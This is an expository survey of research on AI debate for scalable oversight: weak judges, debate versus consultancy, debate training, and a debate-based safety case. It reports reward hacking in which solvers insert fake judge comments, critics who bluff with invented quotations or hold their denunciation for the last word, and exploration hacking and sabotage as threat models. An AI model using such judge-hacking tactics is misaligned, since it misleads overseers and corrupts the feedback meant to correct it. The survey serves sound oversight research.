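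A jury's vote helps only if the jurors make different mistakes. If nine judges all read the 7 as a 1, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer, and adding more judges who misread it the same way won't help. Voudouris and his colleagues predicted that majority votes and larger panels would not remove shared errors, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that expanding juries from three to seven copies of the same model did not make them more accurate. Using different models may not be enough either. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the three best small models tended to err in the same direction, and about 60% to 65% of their mistakes were accepting a wrong solution.

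Voudouris and his co-authors also argue that a jury has to be reliable on every claim that a dishonest debater could steer it towards. Testing the jury on typical questions does not establish this, because a dishonest debater helps to choose the question.

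## Debate before a weaker judge: what the experiments found

Irving and his colleagues said that only experiments could show whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually run these experiments on questions whose answers they already know, so they can tell whether the judge was right. The judge may answer alone, hear two debaters argue for different answers, or hear a single adviser argue unopposed for one answer, which is called consultancy.

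In most of these experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right only half the time, which makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat. It is still a reasonable model of asking an AI system for advice without knowing whether it is honest. Comparing debate with the judge alone is a harder test, because it shows whether hearing the debate helps the judge or makes the judge do worse.

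The judge also has to be weaker than the debaters. Researchers can arrange this by hiding something from the judge, such as a story the debaters have read, or by showing the judge everything but choosing one who is worse at working out the answer. Debaters can help a judge who lacks information just by reporting what they know, if the judge has some way to catch them lying. A judge who lacks ability already has the evidence and needs help seeing what it implies. People who supervise advanced AI systems will probably lack both, and giving them more information would not make up for a lack of ability.

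### Judges who had not read the story

In the early experiments, the debaters were people. Alicia Parrish and her colleagues published two studies in 2022 in which debaters argued about hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the debates did not help the judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a story and hid it from the judge. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the mistakes in consultancy occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. But Michael's team found no benefit from debate when language models did the arguing.

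Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a much clearer result from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge had to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one to a question about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story argued for three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

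Model judges got 48% of the questions right alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. For people, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. In earlier research, people who had read the stories got 89% of the hard questions right, so these judges did nearly as well without reading a word of them. (Khan and colleagues had dropped questions that readers found ambiguous, so readers would probably have scored higher on the ones they kept.)

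The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. When the researchers removed the quotations, model judges did worse, because debaters for the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, model judges did much better than with both. This is slightly awkward for debate as a method, because the arguments apparently helped the side that was wrong, and the judge benefited mainly from having experts search the story for evidence.

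Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of varying skill. Judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. These results are some of the best evidence that truth has an advantage in debate, but a program certified the evidence the debaters used. The models' training also encouraged honesty. Khan and colleagues noticed that the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and a system without that reluctance might lie more convincingly.

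When people picked the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions. People had a good sense of when they were right. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

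### Judges who could see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, as well as questions that involve images. In these tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the judge could not see the text, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

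When the models could choose which answer to argue for, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. Another, the critic, examines it and says whether it agrees and why. The two exchange further speeches, and then a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the usual consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it would not have given.

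The problems were 976 contest programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test in which the solver has to produce an exact grid of coloured squares. The judge could be much weaker than the model it judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so a judge could have looked quite accurate by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who approves them all is 74% accurate but scores only about 42 out of 100 on macro-F1.

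The table shows by how many points debate beat consultancy and how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
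| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the small differences in the other two could easily be due to chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the range is about 7 to 16 points. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A critic could show the judge an input that would make the program fail, or an example in the puzzle that didn't fit the proposed rule.

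Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to offer. The judges also checked less when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when only the proposer argued, but in 31% when both sides did.

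The conclusion is tentative because there were only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The judges that gained ended up within three points of the critic's score, about what they would have got by copying the critic's verdict. Their written reasoning shows them working through the objections, but if this checking had let them catch many of the critic's mistakes, they would probably have done better than the critic.

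When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the judges heard only the proposer, the smaller one scored 69 and the larger one 81. After a debate, both scored about 83 or 84. Debate therefore raised the weaker judge nearly to the level of the stronger one, which gained little because it already scored well without debate.

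Where debate helped, the later speeches rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. In preliminary tests on programming, adding a second proposer who defended its own solution did not help either. The judge seems to have needed only one objection from someone who had looked for a mistake.

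Rebuttals may matter more when the argument is longer. In the debate about 1,024 numbers, Bob needs ten turns to lead the judge to one wrong number, but an input that crashes a program shows the problem directly.

### People who already had an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people on a subject they have strong views about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged several specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks, before and after hearing GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, argue for one side or both.

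Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, moving it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The researchers emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest in the mainstream group, at about 15 points, but this was because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy from 63% to 56% while raising the sceptics' from 59% to 64%.

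In consultancy, a lone adviser often changed people's minds. When people began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, they switched about 75% of the time. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched about 51% of the time, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad. Debate adds an informed opponent, which the chatbot's listeners lacked in the conspiracy theory experiments. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of consultancy sessions ended with someone giving up a right answer, compared with 9% of debates.

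*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. On supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question in three short turns each.

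Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Before the debate, 38 of 92 people answered correctly, and 53 did afterwards. The groups in the other four experiments all began at between 50% and 52%, so this group seems to have started with an unusually high number of wrong answers by chance. If unsure people had simply guessed again, its score would probably have risen towards 50% without any debate. The final score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

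Another group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with other people. Low starting accuracy cannot explain this rise, but it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. The results from the two groups make it likely that debate helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

After the debate, the researchers asked some people a related question instead of the debated one. For example, someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better on a question about a supersonic crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The researchers describe this as the benefit transferring to related subjects, but the difference was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction) and is compatible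 with no transfer. They also point out that people did about as well on related questions as on debated ones, but that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so it does not establish much.

The same debates affected model judges very differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Several other models hardly changed. The researchers suggest that most of the models had already learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information. It could still expose them to a well-argued case for the wrong answer.

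They also gave model judges instructions to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. After a debate, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the true belief were right more often than before, and copies with the false belief were right less often, rather like the people of Boulder and Colorado Springs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, improving from 50% to 60% overall. These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

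In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a more accurate judge when told to judge as a particular participant would, given that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy after a debate rose from 69.8%, about the same as people's, to 78.5%. They do not explain why this should help, and nothing comparable happened in the later study, so relying on it would be risky.

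### Tricks of style

Liu and colleagues used detective stories with known culprits. Each of their 369 judges, who had not read the story, read a single debate in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The study found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

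The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, unnecessary length, logical fallacies or an early framing that influenced how everything after it came across. In some debates this was the side accusing the culprit, and in others it was the side accusing the innocent suspect. The tricks tended to help whichever side used them, so they would be as useful to a liar as to an honest debater. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, but all four estimates were in the same direction, ranging from 7.1 to 11.1 points.

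Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. If a debate failed, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of well-chosen tricks, and ordinary jargon probably does less. The selection is fairly realistic, though, since a system that practised on model judges would also keep what worked.

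Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards the first speaker. But they used only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of each story, so the two stories in which the honest side went first may just have been easier.

About 30% of the judges could correctly say afterwards which side had used a trick. They sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the trick may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may well find a speaker more manipulative once they have decided against that speaker.

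Of the judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Nobody told them what to focus on, so this may only mean that better judges look for physical evidence. It would be worth testing whether telling the other judges to do so helps them.

The model judges that Khan and colleagues used preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and sometimes believed quotations that the program had not verified, despite being told to ignore them. They could also change their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both of its contradictory verdicts. Khan and colleagues limited the length of speeches and had each debate judged in both orders. Averaging over both orders stops a bias towards the first or second position from favouring either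 answer overall, but it does not make the individual verdicts more reliable.

### Several judges

When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose by about four points. In consultancy, the same method made it slightly less accurate. Voting strengthens a judge's existing tendency, and a judge that has accepted a lying consultant's answer once will probably do so again.

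In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people did best with weighted voting, in which confident judges count for more. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 62.5% under ordinary voting. These figures fit 47 and 45 correct groups out of 72, so weighting gained only two groups. The researchers calculated both voting results from verdicts that people had given in other conditions, without running a separate voting experiment.

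Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The students in Neuchâtel improved greatly by talking, but they could demonstrate the answer to one another. A judge who has read in a debate that a market for supersonic flights existed in the 1970s cannot demonstrate it to someone who doubts it, and everyone in the group has read the same debate.

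Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a unanimous verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that did not have to agree, copies in the minority abandoned right answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time, even though they had been more confident in the right ones.

The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges that mixed several models. Minority judges who had the wrong answer corrected themselves 28% of the time, those who had the right answer abandoned it 11% of the time, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers had also told these judges to imitate people with different ages, backgrounds and other traits, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or the variety of characters made the difference.

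### Letting the debaters agree

Weak judges may struggle to follow a dispute between experts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore borrowed an idea from mediation and had the experts try to settle the dispute themselves. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

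Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 graduate-level questions where two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The weak judges answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. They got 49.2% right after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 62.1% after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement.

Cooperation beat debate by almost 13 points, but after a debate the judges did no better than if they had tossed a coin. Each of the two models had proposed an answer and one was right, so a coin toss would get 50%. Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than the judges were under any of these procedures.

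The judge also contributes little. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge the researchers analysed accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. If the models agree on something false, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly accept it. The procedure relies on both models honestly looking for the answer, so it would offer little protection against a dishonest model that was good at persuading the other.

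In a separate comparison, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate did better for the two stronger groups, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. This makes sense if the weakest judges learn nothing from a debate and are better off trusting the experts' conclusion, while stronger judges learn from hearing the experts disagree.

### What the judge could check

The size of the gain from debate depends partly on how much the judge has to learn. Khan and colleagues' judges answered questions about stories they had never seen, so they had a lot of room to improve. A model that already gets 85% of its answers right alone has less room to improve and more correct answers that debate could overturn. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate could lower accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model, but also when the judge was far weaker, which hints that the gap in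 ability can be too wide for debate to help. People presumably know less than the debaters but can still follow an argument in plain English, which may be why debate helped them where it did not help small models.

Whether the judge can check any of the debaters' claims matters at least as much. A verified quotation shows that the words are in the story, even if a dishonest debater supplied it. Similarly, a judge can trace what a program does with a particular input without trusting the critic who suggested it. In both cases the judge relies on a debater to find the right passage or input, but not to be honest about it.

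When the judge can't check any claims, debate mostly replaces one adviser with two who contradict each other. The contradiction warns the judge not to believe either too quickly, which probably explains much of debate's advantage over consultancy, including in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where people abandoned fewer right answers with debate. But it doesn't show the judge which debater is lying, so verdicts can depend on the jargon in the arguments or their length.

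These experiments test the theorems about debate only indirectly. In the theorems, the judge answers only one small question, but in the experiments the judge usually reads the whole exchange and forms an overall impression. Khan and colleagues point out that the original proposal was stricter than their setup in this way. A stricter debate might do better if the debaters could divide questions about masks or supersonic flight into parts that a person can check.

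The debaters in these experiments also had little practice. Most experiments used ordinary models told to argue for a side, and even Khan and colleagues only picked the most persuasive of several drafts. None of the debaters had learned from thousands of verdicts what a particular judge fails to check.

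## Training AI systems to win debates

Developers can train AI debaters through reinforcement learning. The system produces many answers, and each receives a numerical score called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

If the reward depends on convincing a judge, the system may learn to be right, since judges often side with whoever is right. It may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions to mathematical problems and 40% of wrong ones. A model that learns to solve a problem it used to get wrong raises its average reward on that problem from 0.4 to 0.9. But if some phrase makes the judge approve any solution 95% of the time, the model gains more by using the phrase, and the phrase works on every problem. The model can learn this without planning to deceive anyone, if the phrase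 turns up by accident a few times and earns a high reward.

In a debate, an opponent could point out the trick. But training also rewards the opponent for convincing the judge, so the opponent may learn tricks of its own.

### Learning to argue for an assigned side

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in accuracy. Like Khan and colleagues, they used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, argued for assigned answers. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers trained it towards the one that left the judge more confident in its side at the end of the debate.

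After training, the model beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was right 4 percentage points more often when it judged debates between copies of the trained model, although the training had not rewarded the model for making the judge accurate. The researchers trained consultants in a similar way. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

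After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters who did best with the original judge also did best when Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different one. This was much less true of the consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

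The debaters' replies to each other made little difference. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. It was right 68% of the time with only one consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers. The experiment can't show whether training makes a model more truthful, because the model never chose which answer to defend and had to defend the wrong one half the time.

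### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge sets the rewards. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model chose its own answers and played two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

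The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver could at first, but the solver soon overtook it. The researchers used the right answers to measure the results, but not to set the rewards.

When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments into its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

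With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7% on problems the model had not trained on, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training the solver on the true answers, which is roughly like having a perfect judge, gave 77.3%.

Training without a critic gave a score of 72.63, compared with 74.74 with the critic and 77.30 with training on the true answers. The critic therefore gained 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the lowest and highest scores, which Kenton and colleagues describe as recovering 45% of the performance gap.

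This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the researchers trained on the true answers only once. If the real peak for that kind of training were 75.9%, the lower end of their estimated range, the critic would have closed about 65% of the gap. The gain of about two points is probably real, but the researchers treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which somewhat overstates the confidence in it.

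More importantly, accuracy did not collapse after its peak. The researchers could find the peak because they had the correct answers. Developers training a model to write research papers would not know when to stop, and without a critic they might well continue until the model was mostly learning to fool the judge.

### What the critic learned

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that one was correct. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to object to the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Objections to wording seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

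Rewards could also override bad instructions. In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training, it solved the problems about as well as a solver with ordinary instructions. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild test, and an instruction is probably much easier to train away than a goal the model acquired in earlier training.

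In preliminary runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and eventually won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore penalized critics for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the two roles balanced, but 100 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle mistake to the judge. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way.

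They also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then learned to bluff. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy substantially, close to the level it had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. The replies were not especially good arguments, since the solver used capital letters and accused the critic of various things, but they seem to have made the judge look at the mathematics again.

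A critic may recognize that a solution is wrong without being able to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a critic on the true answers. It learned reasonably well to recognize whether solutions were correct when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

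### Why a similar experiment went worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. Both experiments used mathematics, a solver, a critic and a weaker judge, and in both the solver became more accurate. But in the Wells experiment the judge became less reliable during training, because the critic learned to call solutions inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not they were right. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

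The solver improved while the judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The solver loses most debates, but a right solution still wins four times as often as a wrong one, so the solver still gains by being right. If the critic won every debate, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

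Several differences between the experiments might explain why only one of them kept its judge reliable.

The length of the objections is the best supported explanation. Wells's critics could write several hundred words, while Kenton's lost points if they wrote more than 150. When Kenton's critics had no limit, they won almost every time, so the two experiments may not disagree much.

Wells also used a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger judge's reliability fell more slowly. In the DeepMind experiments, weakening the judge likewise made bluffing more successful.

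The problems were also easier. Wells's model could already solve most of them, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave it room to improve. When most solutions are correct, a critic can rarely win with an honest objection, so training will tend to favour dishonest ones. Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic must outdo the judge to be useful, which is harder on an easy task. Wells's stronger judge was nearly perfect at recognizing correct solutions before training began.

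Having the last word probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, and the main results from Wells come from a single training run per condition.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate training more cheaply by simulating its effects without changing a model. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. The problems involved programming, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver always submitted the one of several solutions that did best with the judge, and the critic likewise chose the most damaging of several objections.

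On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked most made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, as it had in the DeepMind study. But an ordinary criticism worked about as well as the most damaging one, so optimizing the critic added almost nothing. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, and possibly worse.

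The two findings may be compatible. A solver that can only choose among 50 existing solutions can't develop a new trick over thousands of attempts, and an untrained critic may be able to handle the tricks in those solutions. A solver in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method does not capture tricks that a model learns on one problem and applies to others. DeepMind found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did, which is some evidence that such tricks spread easily. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from training the critic.

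### From winning debates to being honest in use

Even a model that wins debates by being right might not be honest when people use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, sets out what else would have to be true for the model to be honest in use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by inventing results. It counts the agent as honest if the agent's answers are correct, whatever its motives.

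The argument depends on these assumptions:

- Training finds strategies close to the best ones available to each debater.
- The model does not avoid trying a strategy in order to stop training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking.
- Debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments.
- People can judge the parts into which the debaters divide a question, and dividing it does not hide mistakes, such as a word that changes its meaning from one part to another.
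- Judges make few systematic errors, and an AI model that stands in for them during training copies their judgement accurately.
- Small errors about the parts do not change the conclusion.
- Continued training keeps the agent's answers accurate while people are using it.
- The agent cannot do serious harm with the few errors that remain.

The experiments are most relevant to the assumption about judges. They show that a model can find a judge's systematic errors within a single training run and exploit them on nearly every question. A critic slows this down, but can start exploiting errors itself. The judges were all AI models, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. Human judges might make different mistakes, though Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks work on people too.

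In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but they would lose about 72% of all verdicts, and debaters might learn to make judges confident instead of correct.

There is less evidence that training finds the best strategies. In the DeepMind study, both roles seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, when the solver was still less accurate than the solver trained on the true answers. Training can evidently stop improving debaters before they argue as well as they could.

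Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, the procedure envisaged in the safety case. The estimator is supposed to give accurate probabilities for the prover's smaller claims, but its accuracy did not steadily improve. In one sample debate, it put every claim near 50%, although it could read the relevant passage. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the main one, and training hardly changed its behaviour.

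Guan and Hou argue that these failures reflect a structural mismatch between the theory and reinforcement learning, and are not just a matter of scale. Their evidence does not establish this, because they used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, some of which could barely divide a claim into sensible parts. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. A theorem about skilled debaters has little bearing on models that cannot yet follow the rules. The experiment does show that good incentives are not enough if the model rarely does anything worth rewarding.

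None of the experiments properly tests whether a model would hold back during training. The solver instructed to give wrong answers comes closest, but it did not try to prevent training from changing it. The training studies also did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou had hoped to study them, but their models did not learn well enough, and the other experiments used fairly short arguments. These studies do not show whether small errors would overturn the kinds of conclusions AI researchers need.

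The DeepMind result gives some support to training the agent while people use it. This would be dangerous if more training led to more judge hacking, as it did without a critic. With a critic, accuracy held up over many further training steps, although only on mathematical problems with definite answers. The safety case concerns research tasks that might take a person one to three weeks, where it can be much harder to say what a correct answer is.

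The sketch limits the possible harm by putting the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. Before they use the paper, they hold several debates about whether it contains false claims, and they reject it if it fails even one. But repeating the debate does not help against systematic errors, so an agent that had learned such an error could pass every debate.
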